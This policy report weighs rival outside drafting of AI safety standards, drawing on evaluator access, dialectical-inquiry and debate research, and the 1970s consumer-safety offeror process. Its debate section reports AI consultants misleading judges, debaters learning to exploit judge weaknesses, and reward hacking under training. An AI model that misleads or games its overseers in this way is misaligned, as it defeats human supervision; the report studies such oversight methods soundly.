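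A METR report of 5 November illustrates how redaction limits what outside drafters can learn. METR had about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, under an arrangement that predates the embedded programme, and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic removed much of the supporting detail. METR said that this included some of the findings that most informed its view of the risks, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that the detail was commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A legislator can act on METR's overall figure, but a drafter who wanted a safeguard to start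 at a particular speed of progress would need the measurements behind it.

Embedded evaluators know the most, but a regulator would probably do better to have them supply the evidence and someone else write the rival draft. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two already run a joint business group. Accenture would therefore not count as an independent author. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it needs companies to give it access. METR and Redwood told Reuters that, in writing and redacting their report on the Hugging Face break-in, they made judgment calls shaped by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. An evaluator that proposed a strict standard could face the same pressure.

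### Trade secrets, security and competition law

Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Explaining why a safeguard works may reveal how the company trains its models, and a competitor could copy those methods. The usual remedy is a confidentiality agreement, which sometimes allows only part of the outside team to read the most sensitive material, on the company's premises. But a drafter who chose a 24-hour deadline after reading confidential logs couldn't tell commenters why 24 hours was right. The regulator's staff would have to read the same logs and vouch for the reasoning.

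Companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters. This would protect secrets, but an outside drafter needs to compare companies to know whether one company's safeguard would work at the others.

Sharing technical material also creates a security risk, because the log of a break-in can help someone repeat it and each outsider with a copy is another target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Keeping the material at the developer's offices reduces this risk but slows the work. The Hugging Face investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They had to hand much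 of the reading to AI agents whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Competition law matters most when developers share costs and plans. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic exchanged release dates or the cost of their safeguards, an antitrust authority could suspect them of coordinating. Each company can instead send its figures to a neutral body that publishes only combined ones. But with so few companies, combined figures can still reveal a lot. If the body published an average for three developers, each could subtract its own figure and learn the average of the other two. With two developers, each would learn the other's exact figure. Publishing broad ranges or older data reduces the problem, but old costs may be a poor guide to the costs of current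 models.

### A minimum file for every author

An outside author could write a usable draft without seeing everything the developer knows. The table lists the minimum evidence that would need to be shared in a contest, in confidence where necessary, and what could probably be obtained under existing powers.

| Contents of the file | What current law could compel |
|---|---|
| Every safety test run on current models, with its setup and result, including abandoned tests | The EU could probably demand much of this for models on its market |
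| A year's alarms and incidents, with the times of first suspicion and confirmation, the cause, and whether each arose in internal use | California requires reports of qualifying incidents, and the EU can ask for records of serious ones; false alarms are probably outside both |
| A range for the cost of each safeguard in staff time, computing power and delay | Probably nothing |
| Broad expectations for the capabilities of models due in the next year | Probably nothing |
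| A list of what the developer withheld and why, checked by an auditor | No direct power; Illinois will require audits of compliance from 2028 |

The list of tests has to include abandoned ones so that officials know which results are missing. Employees could help expose omissions. The EU has launched a tool that lets them confidentially report possible violations of the AI Act, according to Financial Express.

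Even where the law gives officials this information, they may not be allowed to share it with outside drafters. New legislation could allow them to. Until then, a regulator could consider a developer's draft only if the developer shared its records with every other drafter. A developer could refuse and submit no draft, but it would then risk having to follow a standard written by people who had never seen its logs.

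## Whether a regulator can judge between experts who know more

Even if a developer shared its logs with every drafter, officials would still have to choose between people who understand those logs better than they do. Suppose one expert tells New York's new office that early incident reports are nearly always false alarms, and another says they are the only useful warning. The office may not be able to check either claim. Planners, psychologists and AI researchers have studied how someone in this position can best use expert advice. Their evidence comes from business exercises, reading tests and disputes over facts, but none of it comes from a contest between safety standards.

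### Building two plans from the same facts

In *The Design of Inquiring Systems* (1971), the American philosopher C. West Churchman asked how to design a system that produces knowledge. He considered whether each of five schools of philosophy could be the basis for such a design, as Linden, Kuhn and colleagues explain in *Churchman's Inquiring Systems*. Churchman took his model of organised disagreement from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who thought that ideas develop through conflict.

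Churchman's *Hegelian Inquiring System* (1966), a working paper, contains an earlier version of that model and discusses at length how to know whom to trust. People accept that Jones is an expert because Smith says so, but somebody has to vouch for Smith. If Jones does it, the argument is circular, and if Brown does it, somebody has to vouch for Brown. A layperson can still decide to trust experts and accept occasional mistakes, since checking their advice would take years of training. But to judge whether that is worthwhile, the layperson needs to know how often experts are wrong, and has to ask an expert to find out.

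Churchman also argued that data support a conclusion only when combined with a picture of the whole situation. In his inventory example, a company's records show what it cost to place past orders, but they are a poor guide if the company could switch to a cheaper supplier. An AI developer's false-alarm rate has the same weakness. If a hypothetical monitor raised 200 alarms last year and 190 were false, the developer could cite that rate to argue against early reporting. An outside author could reply that the developer set the monitor badly, or that the ten real incidents matter more.

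Churchman's solution was to build the best possible case for each of two opposed conclusions from the same data. The best case for a conclusion uses the worldview under which the data support it most. The first conclusion's opponent is whichever other conclusion has the strongest best case. Churchman calls this opponent the "deadliest enemy" of the first conclusion, and it is usually more than a denial of it. The deadliest enemy of the Democratic Party, for example, is the Republican Party, which has a programme of its own. By this rule, a regulator that already has a developer's draft should look for the strongest alternative, which may not be the strictest one.

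A third observer then watches the two sides and tries to form a wider view that explains why they disagree. In a contest between drafts, this would be the regulator's job, but Churchman admitted that his design gives little guidance on how to do it. His other doubts were that two opponents can share the same narrow outlook, that there is no obvious reason to stop at two, and that fully examining every view suits people for whom time and money don't matter.

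Richard Mason turned the idea into a procedure for company planners in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969). The planners list the assumptions behind the company's existing plan, then write a counter-plan based on different but plausible ones. Advocates of each plan go through the same data item by item and explain how it supports their side. The managers making the decision listen, decide which assumptions they believe, and base their plan on those. The method became known as dialectical inquiry. According to *A Communication Model of Dialectical Inquiring Systems*, its central principle is that people can understand an issue only by watching the strongest possible debate about it.

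Devil's advocacy takes less work than writing a counter-plan, because the critic looks for errors and hidden assumptions in the plan but doesn't have to propose anything better. A devil's advocate does roughly what a commenter does to an agency's proposed rule, while the author of a counter-plan does what a rival drafter would do. Experiments that compare the two methods therefore come fairly close to testing whether a regulator needs a second draft or just a good critic of the first.

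### Whether a counter-plan beats criticism

*An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems* notes that early field studies reported positive reactions from managers but did not show that the method led to better plans. Cosier, a management researcher, suggested that companies might get the same benefits from a devil's advocate without having to write an alternative plan. When he compared the methods in an experiment with three decision contexts, he found no significant difference overall.

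Many of these experiments used a prediction task, in which people learn to forecast an outcome from several clues. Schweiger and Finger (1984) warned in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy* that the task and the order in which researchers presented the material might explain some of the conflicting results.

In a 1986 laboratory study, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared groups that made strategic decisions using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus. Both forms of organised conflict led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy, but did not lead to better recommendations. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) later offered an explanation in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*. Groups that used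 either conflict method did better than their average member, so the methods seem to help a group use what its abler members know.

In the 1986 study, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied than members of the groups that used conflict methods, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to work together again. This may not always hold, because *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) found that dialectical inquiry left participants in a business game, both students and experienced managers, more satisfied than either alternative and their simulated companies in a better long-term position. But dialectical inquiry takes more preparation than devil's advocacy, because somebody has to write the second plan.

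Reviews of this research support opposition in general more clearly than they support counter-plans. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 summary found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that both methods worked better than having a group rely on expert advice without organised conflict. A regulator with one draft is roughly in the position of that group.

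A regulator that can't afford a contest would probably gain a good deal by paying a capable critic to attack the developer's draft. The extra benefit of a complete rival draft is less certain, but in the 1986 study it came from exposing assumptions. A regulator most needs help with exposing assumptions, because a definition of a term such as "deployed" can exclude a whole class of incidents without anyone noticing.

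The critic should probably believe the criticism. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared sincere dissenters with people playing devil's advocate. Sincere dissent did more to stimulate good thinking than any of the three versions of the role-play. One likely reason is that people can dismiss an objection more easily when they know the speaker is only doing a job. A regulator may therefore get less from asking one of its own staff to argue against the developer's draft than from finding an author who thinks the draft is wrong.

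Sincere opponents can be harder to work with, though. De Dreu and Weingart's analysis of many studies found that teams with more conflict tended to perform worse and be less satisfied, even when the conflict was about the task rather than personalities. Failing teams may also argue more, so conflict need not be the cause. Still, a regulator that wants opposition should probably keep the rival drafters in separate teams and manage their exchanges.

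### Hearing one expert or two

AI researchers took up the question to learn how people could supervise AI systems that understand a subject better than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person, or a weaker AI model, decides which answer is right. Researchers usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for an answer the experimenters assign. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

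*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers. The experts could read the whole passage, but the judges saw only the quotations that the experts chose to show them. With human experts, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single consultant. Dishonest consultants fooled them in 40% of cases, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. When AI models played the experts, debate had no advantage. Michael and colleagues thought this was partly because the models of the time were bad at arguing for wrong answers.

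Akbir Khan and colleagues used similar hidden passages in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% without help to 88%, and AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. It also beat consultancy no matter how confident judges had to be for their answers to count. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but a stronger consultant made them less accurate and more likely to agree with it. If this holds outside the laboratory, a company's skilled advocates are more likely to mislead a regulator that hears only from them than one that also hears from an equally skilled opponent.

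Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate in 2024 on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, with weak AI models judging stronger ones. When the judge could see the same material as the debaters, it did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering alone. Part of the benefit in the earlier studies may therefore have come from the debaters quoting passages that the judge couldn't read.

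More recent studies have tested people who begin with strong or mistaken beliefs, as many officials and commenters will. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on Covid-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease, such as whether cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. After debates between two AI advisers, they judged 70.1% of claims correctly, up from 63.2% beforehand. After hearing one adviser, they judged 60.0% correctly, slightly fewer than before. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was 15 percentage points for people with mainstream views but under 5 points for sceptics, and the sceptics' result could be due to chance.

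*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants on unfamiliar developments in science and technology. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant made no significant difference. Even with debate, accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

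| Experts and judges | After one expert | After a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts, human judges (2023) | 74% | 84% |
| AI experts, human judges (2023) | 80% | 78% |
| AI experts, human judges, Covid-19 claims (2025) | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| AI experts, human judges, science and technology (2026) | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| AI experts, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, science and technology (2026) | 76.6% | 78.9% |

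In the last row, both methods made Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, less accurate than it was before it heard any arguments, when it was right about 85% of the time. The drop after debate was smaller and not statistically significant. Another model, GPT-5.2, improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Officials may ask AI tools to read long drafts for them, as the Hugging Face investigators did with much of their reading. They should first check whether the tool judges better or worse after it reads both sides.

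Carro and colleagues also found that when people in small groups read a debate and their answers were put to a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussing the question afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Requiring identical AI judges to reach consensus significantly lowered their accuracy, mostly because panels that began with a well-informed majority got worse. A regulator with several reviewers could ask each to record a view on every disputed clause before they meet.

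### How often the developer is right

Consultancy may be too weak a baseline for evaluating debate, because a real expert isn't wrong half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a more realistic case. They told participants that an AI model was right most of the time but not always, and used questions on which it was right 75% of the time. One group read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it, and the other questioned it without reading them first. Reading both sides helped when the model was wrong, but not overall.

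Their second study is more worrying for a regulator that plans to check a developer's draft by itself. Participants read the model's answers and then researched the questions online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

Rahman and colleagues' detailed results allow a rough estimate of when a second expert is worth hearing. Judges who heard one adviser were right in about 84% of sessions when it argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If an adviser is right with probability *p*, judges who hear it alone will be right with probability

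0.84 × *p* + 0.37 × (1 − *p*).

Debate gave 70%. On these figures, it does better than a lone adviser only if the adviser is right less than about 70% of the time. The estimate is rough, partly because an adviser that picks its own side may argue differently from one with an assigned side. Nobody knows how often a lone adviser would be right about the disputed clauses of a developer's draft.

Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure if some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose a developer's draft has 100 disputed clauses, 80 sound and 20 too weak, and judges in a debate are right 70% of the time about both kinds.

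| | Weak clauses accepted | Sound clauses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing the developer alone | about 13 | about 13 |
| Hearing a debate | about 6 | about 24 |

Debate produces more mistakes in total, about 30 instead of 25, but halves the number of weak clauses that get through. A regulator should prefer debate in this case if accepting a weak clause does at least 1.7 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. The ratio is probably much higher for a clause meant to prevent a catastrophe. It may be lower for a clause about the format of an annual report, and the regulator could reasonably accept the developer's text there.

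### What makes an opponent useful

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had an AI model defend its own answer to a coding or logic problem, rather than one assigned to it. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed with the answer and why. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.

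The critic helped when it was clearly better than the judge at recognising a correct answer, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of only reporting that the two sides disagreed. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did far less checking once the critic joined. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that an outside author can be useful without knowing as much as the developer, as long as the author knows more than the regulator. For incident reporting, someone who has run an aviation or nuclear reporting system might qualify.

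Judges improved mostly by rejecting wrong answers more often. They did not reject many more correct ones, so the trade-off may be less severe than in the example of 100 clauses. But the critic only had to assess the proposer's answer, not produce its own. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and rebuttals added no measurable improvement. A good comment may therefore do nearly as well as a rival draft on problems with checkable answers.

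That result may not carry over to a safety standard. A critic of computer code can show an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can run the program to check. A critic who says a reporting deadline is too long has to show that a shorter one would work, which is difficult without writing the definitions and procedures that go with it. Elasky and colleagues say that no one has tested whether the result carries over to subjects without such checks.

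Expecting a contest might also change how experts behave, which one-off experiments can't measure. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained AI models with debate and found that they were less likely to learn to please the judge without doing the task properly. This benefit emerged over the course of training. Carro and colleagues cite another recent training study in which debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Companies and advocacy groups would probably learn from repeated contests both to do the work properly and to exploit the regulator's weaknesses. Economic models of advocacy also give reasons to expect both more effort and more exaggeration.

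### From quiz questions to safety standards

The experimenters could check whether their judges were right because they knew the answers. A regulator may wait years to find out whether a 24-hour reporting deadline was better than 15 days, and if no serious incident happens, it may never find out. This makes it hard for the regulator to learn which advisers to believe, or to improve its own judgment through practice.

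Many disagreements between drafts also mix facts with values. Two informed experts can help an official estimate how many early reports turn out to be false, but deciding how many false reports are worth accepting to catch one real incident earlier takes a value judgment. Churchman observed that experts can supply facts but can't say what people's ultimate values should be. A regulator should separate the factual questions from the value questions before it hears the authors, and either decide the value questions itself or get the answers from a legislature. Otherwise, an author can present a preference for fewer reports as a technical finding.

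Real standards are longer than the debates in the experiments, so a regulator would have more chances to make mistakes. Carro and colleagues limited each debater to three turns of 100 words, and Rahman and colleagues' sessions lasted about 11 minutes on average. Two complete drafts might disagree on 30 clauses. An official who was right 70% of the time would get about nine of them wrong, and some errors could make others worse, for example if a broad definition of "incident" were paired with a very short deadline. But officials would have weeks instead of minutes, technical staff, and the power to demand more evidence. They would probably do better than volunteers recruited online, though no experiment has tested how much better.

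The biggest difference between these studies and a contest of rival drafts may be access to evidence. In most of the studies both debaters could see the same material, and in the 2023 and 2024 experiments they could show the judge genuine quotations from it. An outside author without the developer's logs is more like a debater who hasn't read the passage. The results in favour of debate therefore apply to a contest only if the regulator first gives every author the same evidence.

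### What multiple advocacy requires

Governments have also tried to organise disagreement among experts. The political scientist Alexander George studied how American presidents get advice, and in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972) he proposed a managed form of debate. The president's staff would make sure that each serious option has an advocate, make up for differences in the advocates' resources, and look for faults in the process before they affect the decision. If nobody inside the organisation would argue for an option, an outside advocate could.

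George thought the method would work only if the advocates had roughly comparable information, competence and influence, someone at the top oversaw the process, and there was enough time for a real exchange. He also warned about plans whose main assumptions only their own advocates had examined. A developer's draft has this fault if no outsider knows enough to question it.

An AI regulator could equalise some resources fairly easily. It could pay outside authors, lend them technical staff and limit the length of the arguments that accompany each draft, so that a large company can't overwhelm officials with documents. The experiments similarly equalised the debaters' turns. Information and competence are harder to equalise, so this condition is achievable for incident reporting but not yet for safeguards inside a model.

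A neutral manager should be possible but would need protection. George wanted an official to maintain the quality of the debate without taking sides, and gave the example of Robert Cutler, who managed national security meetings for President Eisenhower. Cutler seems to have had much less influence than the role would require. Moens, in *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, studies the job under President Carter, whose national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was also a forceful advocate for his own policies. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, a review of three decades of research, describes a president's problem as avoiding both too much conformity and destructive conflict among advisers. A manager who wants one side to win is likely to cause one of these problems.

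None of the existing AI bodies fits the role perfectly. CAISI writes its own guidance, so it would sometimes be managing a contest in which its own draft was competing, and Britain's AISI needs the companies' goodwill. New York's office has no draft to defend yet, and could appoint one official to run the contest and another to choose the standard. The manager would need the authority to bring in another author when all the drafts share an assumption, and to send a question back when the authors haven't answered each other's arguments.

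Enough time is the condition a regulator is most likely to lack. For example, if authors took four months to write complete drafts under the FRONTIER Act's 180-day limit, the Commerce Department would have about two months left for criticism, replies, testing and a decision. The department could instead ask for rival versions of a few important definitions and pay critics to review everything else.

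## How a US safety regulator invited outside drafts, 1972 to 1981

The United States once came fairly close to holding contests between outside drafts of safety standards, for products such as lawn mowers and matchbooks. The *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) created the Consumer Product Safety Commission to regulate household goods. Section 7 required the Commission to ask outsiders for a standard before writing one itself. Officials called this the offeror process, after the "offerors" who volunteered to write standards.

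The offeror process was partly a response to critics of notice and comment, who had told Congress that agencies changed very little after they published a proposal. It let members of the public help write the proposal. The alternative was formal rulemaking, which resembles a trial and had sometimes taken eight to ten years. The Commission gave this account in its reply to *The Consumer Product Safety Commission Needs To Issue Safety Standards Faster* (1977), an audit by the Comptroller General of the United States, who heads the General Accounting Office and audits the government for Congress.

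### From a published hazard to an outside draft

The Commission first published a notice that named the product and the risk, stated that a standard was necessary and described any relevant standards it knew of. Anyone outside the Commission, including other government agencies, then had 30 days to submit an existing standard or offer to write a new one. If an existing standard from a qualified organisation would reduce the risk, the Commission could propose that text and ignore the offers. Otherwise it had to accept at least one offer if any came from a technically competent group that seemed likely to finish on time. It could accept several, and it could pay part of a group's costs if it thought this would lead to a better standard.

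The offeror's draft was only a recommendation. The Commission decided whether to propose it, took written and oral comments, and had to find that the final rule was reasonably necessary and in the public interest.

The Act also required offerors to support their drafts with test data or other documents and, where appropriate, to include a method for testing compliance. They had to let interested people, including consumers, take part, and keep public records of how the draft developed, including the comments they received and any dissenting views. Someone who thought the draft ignored a hazard could therefore put the objection on record before the Commission had a proposal to defend. Part of the public record for an AI standard would have to stay closed if the drafter relied on a developer's confidential logs.

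The time limits were tight. Offerors had to finish within 150 days of the notice, and the Commission had to publish a proposal within 210 days. It then had 60 days to issue or withdraw the rule, for a total of 270 days. The auditors counted 330 because they started the 150 days when the Commission accepted an offer. The Commission could extend any of these limits if it published a good reason.

### When the Commission could write its own draft

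Once the Commission had accepted an offer, it could not propose a rule on the same risk, write its own draft or hire anyone else to write one, unless it found that no offeror was making satisfactory progress. But Congress let the Commission write its own draft at the same time if the only offeror was a company that made, distributed or sold the product.

Congress allowed companies to write the standards that would bind them, but it let the regulator prepare a rival draft when a company was the sole author. This safeguard takes few resources, and an AI regulator with technical staff could copy it.

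But the exception's wording left gaps. Read literally, the exception did not apply if two manufacturers were each writing a draft, because neither was the sole offeror. It also listed manufacturers, distributors and retailers but not trade associations or other organisations close to an industry. The auditors described it as covering an offeror that "represented" a manufacturer, which is broader than the Act's wording.

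The standard for television sets shows why this might matter. Underwriters Laboratories, which had already published voluntary standards for televisions, had offered to write it. The Commission said the group's draft relied heavily on companies' voluntary compliance with those standards, so it called Underwriters Laboratories to a public meeting and told it to write a standard that could stand by itself. Read literally, the rules did not let the Commission start its own draft as a backup, because Underwriters Laboratories didn't make or sell televisions. An AI law with a similar exception would need to cover industry bodies such as the one Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, and probably also auditors who depend on developers for work.

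### The power mower standard

Power mowers, architectural glass, swimming pool slides, extension cords and matches were among the first products listed when CPSC (1974) announced its rules for the process in May. The mower manufacturers' association, the Outdoor Power Equipment Institute, had already asked the Commission in August 1973 to start a proceeding and adopt the industry's voluntary standard, which was in effect a developer's draft. The Commission agreed that mowers needed a standard but refused to propose the industry's text. The auditors later noted that the Commission had found the existing voluntary standards inadequate in every proceeding it started.

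In July, CPSC (1974) invited offers from any individual or group technically competent to manage the work. It warned that it would rarely contribute money and that it expected volunteers or other funders to cover most of the work. Four groups offered to write the standard and two more submitted existing standards. In October, CPSC (1974) chose Consumers Union, the non-profit that publishes *Consumer Reports*. The commission contributed $66,745 for administration and consumers' travel, and held another $25,000 in reserve for machine-shop work and tests.

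Consumers Union shared the drafting with industry representatives and consumers, though it seems a clear example of an independent author. It appointed members of both groups to each of its two committees, one for the blades and one for engines and controls. Meetings were open to the public, and people who couldn't attend could receive every draft by post and comment on it.

The 150 days ran out on 19 December. The Commission had spent 87 of those days calling for offers and choosing between them, so Consumers Union had about nine weeks to write a safety standard for every kind of power mower. It asked for more time, received six more months, and delivered its draft in July 1975.

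The draft covered almost every mower hazard, including thrown stones, burns, electric shocks, fuel fires and rollovers. In May 1977, almost two years later, the Commission published a similarly broad proposal. After receiving more than 100 comments, it decided in June 1978 to deal first with blade injuries from walk-behind mowers, and it issued a rule covering only those injuries in February 1979.

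| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| The industry's petition to the call for offers | August 1973 to July 1974 | 11 |
| Choosing an offeror | July to October 1974 | 3 |
| Consumers Union writes its draft | October 1974 to July 1975 | 9 |
| The Commission evaluates and revises the draft | July 1975 to May 1977 | 22 |
| Comments, narrowing and final rule | May 1977 to February 1979 | 21 |

Consumers Union spent only nine of the 66 months drafting, but its draft probably caused some of the later delay. The Commission thought several provisions lacked an adequate technical rationale, so it asked for more justification and tried to supply some itself. About half the provisions were dropped because they were too strict or because neither side could justify them.

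Consumers Union had anticipated the problem. While drafting its standard, it asked the official monitoring its work how much technical support each provision would need. The official didn't answer, because the Commission's policy was to leave offerors alone.

### The mower rule in court

The final rule required a mower's blade to stop within three seconds after the operator let go of the handle. It also required shields that kept out a foot-shaped probe, and a warning label. The manufacturers' association challenged nearly all of this, while a consumer, John Hayward, argued that the blade should stop in two seconds or less. In *Southland Mower Company v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (Gee, 1980), the appeals court upheld the rule except for one test.

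An experiment that Consumers Union ran while drafting the standard helped support the three-second limit. In it, 100 people each tried 25 times to reach the blade of a simulated mower after letting go of the control. The final report gave times of 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but an earlier summary had given 1.66 to 4.90 seconds, and nobody explained the difference. But there were also three other studies, as well as evidence that faster brakes cost more. The court accepted three seconds as a reasonable compromise, even though some people would still be quick enough to hurt themselves.

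The Commission also wanted to require the foot-probe test at the chute that throws out the cut grass, but it lost on that point. Its evidence was one injury in a non-random sample of 36. The industry was challenging the requirement in court, although its own voluntary standard included a test of the same area. Gee held that a private standard can help show that a requirement is reasonable but can't prove that it is needed. An AI regulator that borrowed a clause from a company's safety framework might face the same objection if its rules had to pass a similar legal test.

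It is unclear whether the public would have been better off with the industry's draft. The Commission expected the blade-stop provisions to prevent about 46,500 injuries a year, nearly 80% of the injuries the whole rule would prevent. Gee mentions industry counterparts to the chute test, the shield-strength test and the warning label, but none to the blade-stop requirement. Adopting the industry's text in 1973 would therefore probably have protected mower owners several years earlier, but less effectively.

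The 1972 Act didn't let the Commission use the industry's text as a temporary standard while Consumers Union worked on a better one. Once the Commission accepted Consumers Union's offer, it could not propose any other rule on the same risks until the drafting period ended or Consumers Union failed to make progress. A law that invites rival drafts should explicitly allow a temporary standard while those drafts are being written.

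### Why the standards took so long

By June 1977, after four years of work, the Commission had issued standards for three products: swimming pool slides, architectural glass and matchbooks. These standards took an average of 834 days, about two and a half times the auditors' guideline. Standards for mowers, televisions and aluminum wiring were still unfinished after an average of 845 days.

Outside drafting accounts for some of this. Volunteers from consumer groups and industry had to learn a lot of technical material and get used to working together. By the Commission's account, every offeror except the one for matchbooks asked for more time. The matchbook offeror, the American Society for Testing and Materials, said it had skipped useful technical work to meet the deadline. The Commission then asked it to justify some of its requirements, such as one that a match go out within 15 seconds.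 This took up six months of the evaluation, so hurrying may not have saved any time.

The Commission could have avoided some of the delay without giving up outside authors. Its staff attended meetings only as observers, because the Commission feared that direct participation would stifle the offerors' creativity. The staff also had no clear procedures for evaluating a finished draft, and they blamed many of the delays on this. The Comptroller General of the United States recommended that the Commission define the observers' duties and set criteria for judging drafts. The Commission replied that a rigid, step-by-step evaluation would be inappropriate because every product raises different technical questions. Those differences are a fair reason to avoid a rigid procedure, but they don't explain why Consumers Union couldn't find out how much evidence it needed.

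By the time of the audit, the Commission had started to change its approach. When it invited offers to develop a standard for miniature Christmas tree lights in 1977, it gave potential offerors everything it knew about the lights, including injury data, economic information and promising approaches to a standard. This resembles giving everyone who drafts an AI standard the same evidence. The Commission then lent technical experts and laboratory services to the offeror it chose, the National Consumers League, and was hiring someone to put the draft into official form. It couldn't yet say whether the new approach had worked, and it insisted that the Act's deadlines would have been unrealistic even with active help from its staff.

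Poor injury data would have slowed the Commission's own drafters too. Its main database used reports from 119 hospital emergency rooms, which didn't record how people were using a product or what caused the accident. When the Commission called for a standard on pool slides, it estimated that swimming pools were associated with 42,000 injuries a year but did not say how many involved slides, and it had investigated only two slide accidents in depth. The offeror had to study the causes itself, and the Commission's staff did another study after receiving the draft, so the evaluation took 108 days instead of 60.

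The Commission also chose a bad scope for its architectural glass standard. A petition had asked for rules on glass doors, storm doors and shower panels. The Commission added windows, although it had little information on how windows injured people, then extended the deadline by three months partly to find out, and finally left windows out. The offeror's claim that a narrower standard could have come out three years earlier can't be right, because the Commission only called for offers in May 1974 and issued the standard in January 1977. Still, the decision to include windows clearly caused some of the delay.

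A lack of money may have made the data problem worse. At the hearings recorded in the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Regulatory Reform* (1976), Representative John Moss called the injury information system "the brain of the agency". He warned that it would degrade further under President Ford's proposed budget, which gave the Commission $37 million instead of the $41.1 million it had asked for.

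The Commission also had trouble deciding what to work on. It thought the Act required it to give priority to products for which it had granted a petition, and four of its first six standards began that way. Its former chairman told Congress that standards for ten of these petitions might prevent 155,000 injuries a year, while work on the ten most dangerous product categories might address 1.2 million. The Commission did not rank its projects until June 1977, and until then it spread its staff over far more projects than it could finish. This helps explain why the first three standards covered products involved in less than 1% of emergency-room injuries from consumer products, so that low share is very weak evidence about whether outsiders should write drafts.

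Weak evidence also led to defeats in court. The first three standards were all challenged, and Gee's summary shows that the Commission lost on at least one point each time. One court threw out the pool-slide warning signs, which the Commission had never tested. Another struck down matchbook requirements that no injury data supported, and a third told the Commission to reconsider how it treated wired glass. An agency that has to defend each clause separately needs evidence for each one, whoever wrote it.

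Nobody can say how many of the 834 days were due to outside drafting, because the Commission had not yet issued a standard under the Act that its own staff had written. The Commission complained that the auditors had ignored how long other agencies take over complex safety rules. The mower dates and the auditors' examples suggest that evaluation caused more of the delay than drafting did. But a draft written without guidance or good data takes longer to evaluate. An AI regulator that called for drafts before it had decent incident records would probably have the same trouble.

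### Four bidders and one draft

The Act allowed the Commission to accept several offers for the same product, which could have produced rival finished drafts but probably never did. The audit and the Commission's reply discuss seven products. They describe a single offeror for six of them (mowers, slides, matchbooks, glass, televisions and Christmas tree lights) and don't make clear how many worked on the seventh, aluminum wiring. A second draft of one of these standards may survive in an archive, but none of the official accounts mentions one.

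The Commission compared the four groups that offered to write the mower standard on their competence, their plans and their chances of finishing on time, then received one draft. In the terms used for AI standards, this was single-draft review with an open competition to be the author. The case shows that a regulator can find an independent author and persuade industry to take part in that author's work. With only one draft, it can't show whether officials choose well between finished drafts, or whether authors write better ones when they have a rival.

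The Commission came closest to comparing rival drafts when it had two complete mower standards, the industry's voluntary one and Consumers Union's draft. But it had rejected the industry's standard as a proposal before Consumers Union began work, and there is no sign that it later tested the two on the same set of accidents. If it had, it might have learned earlier which of Consumers Union's additions it could defend.

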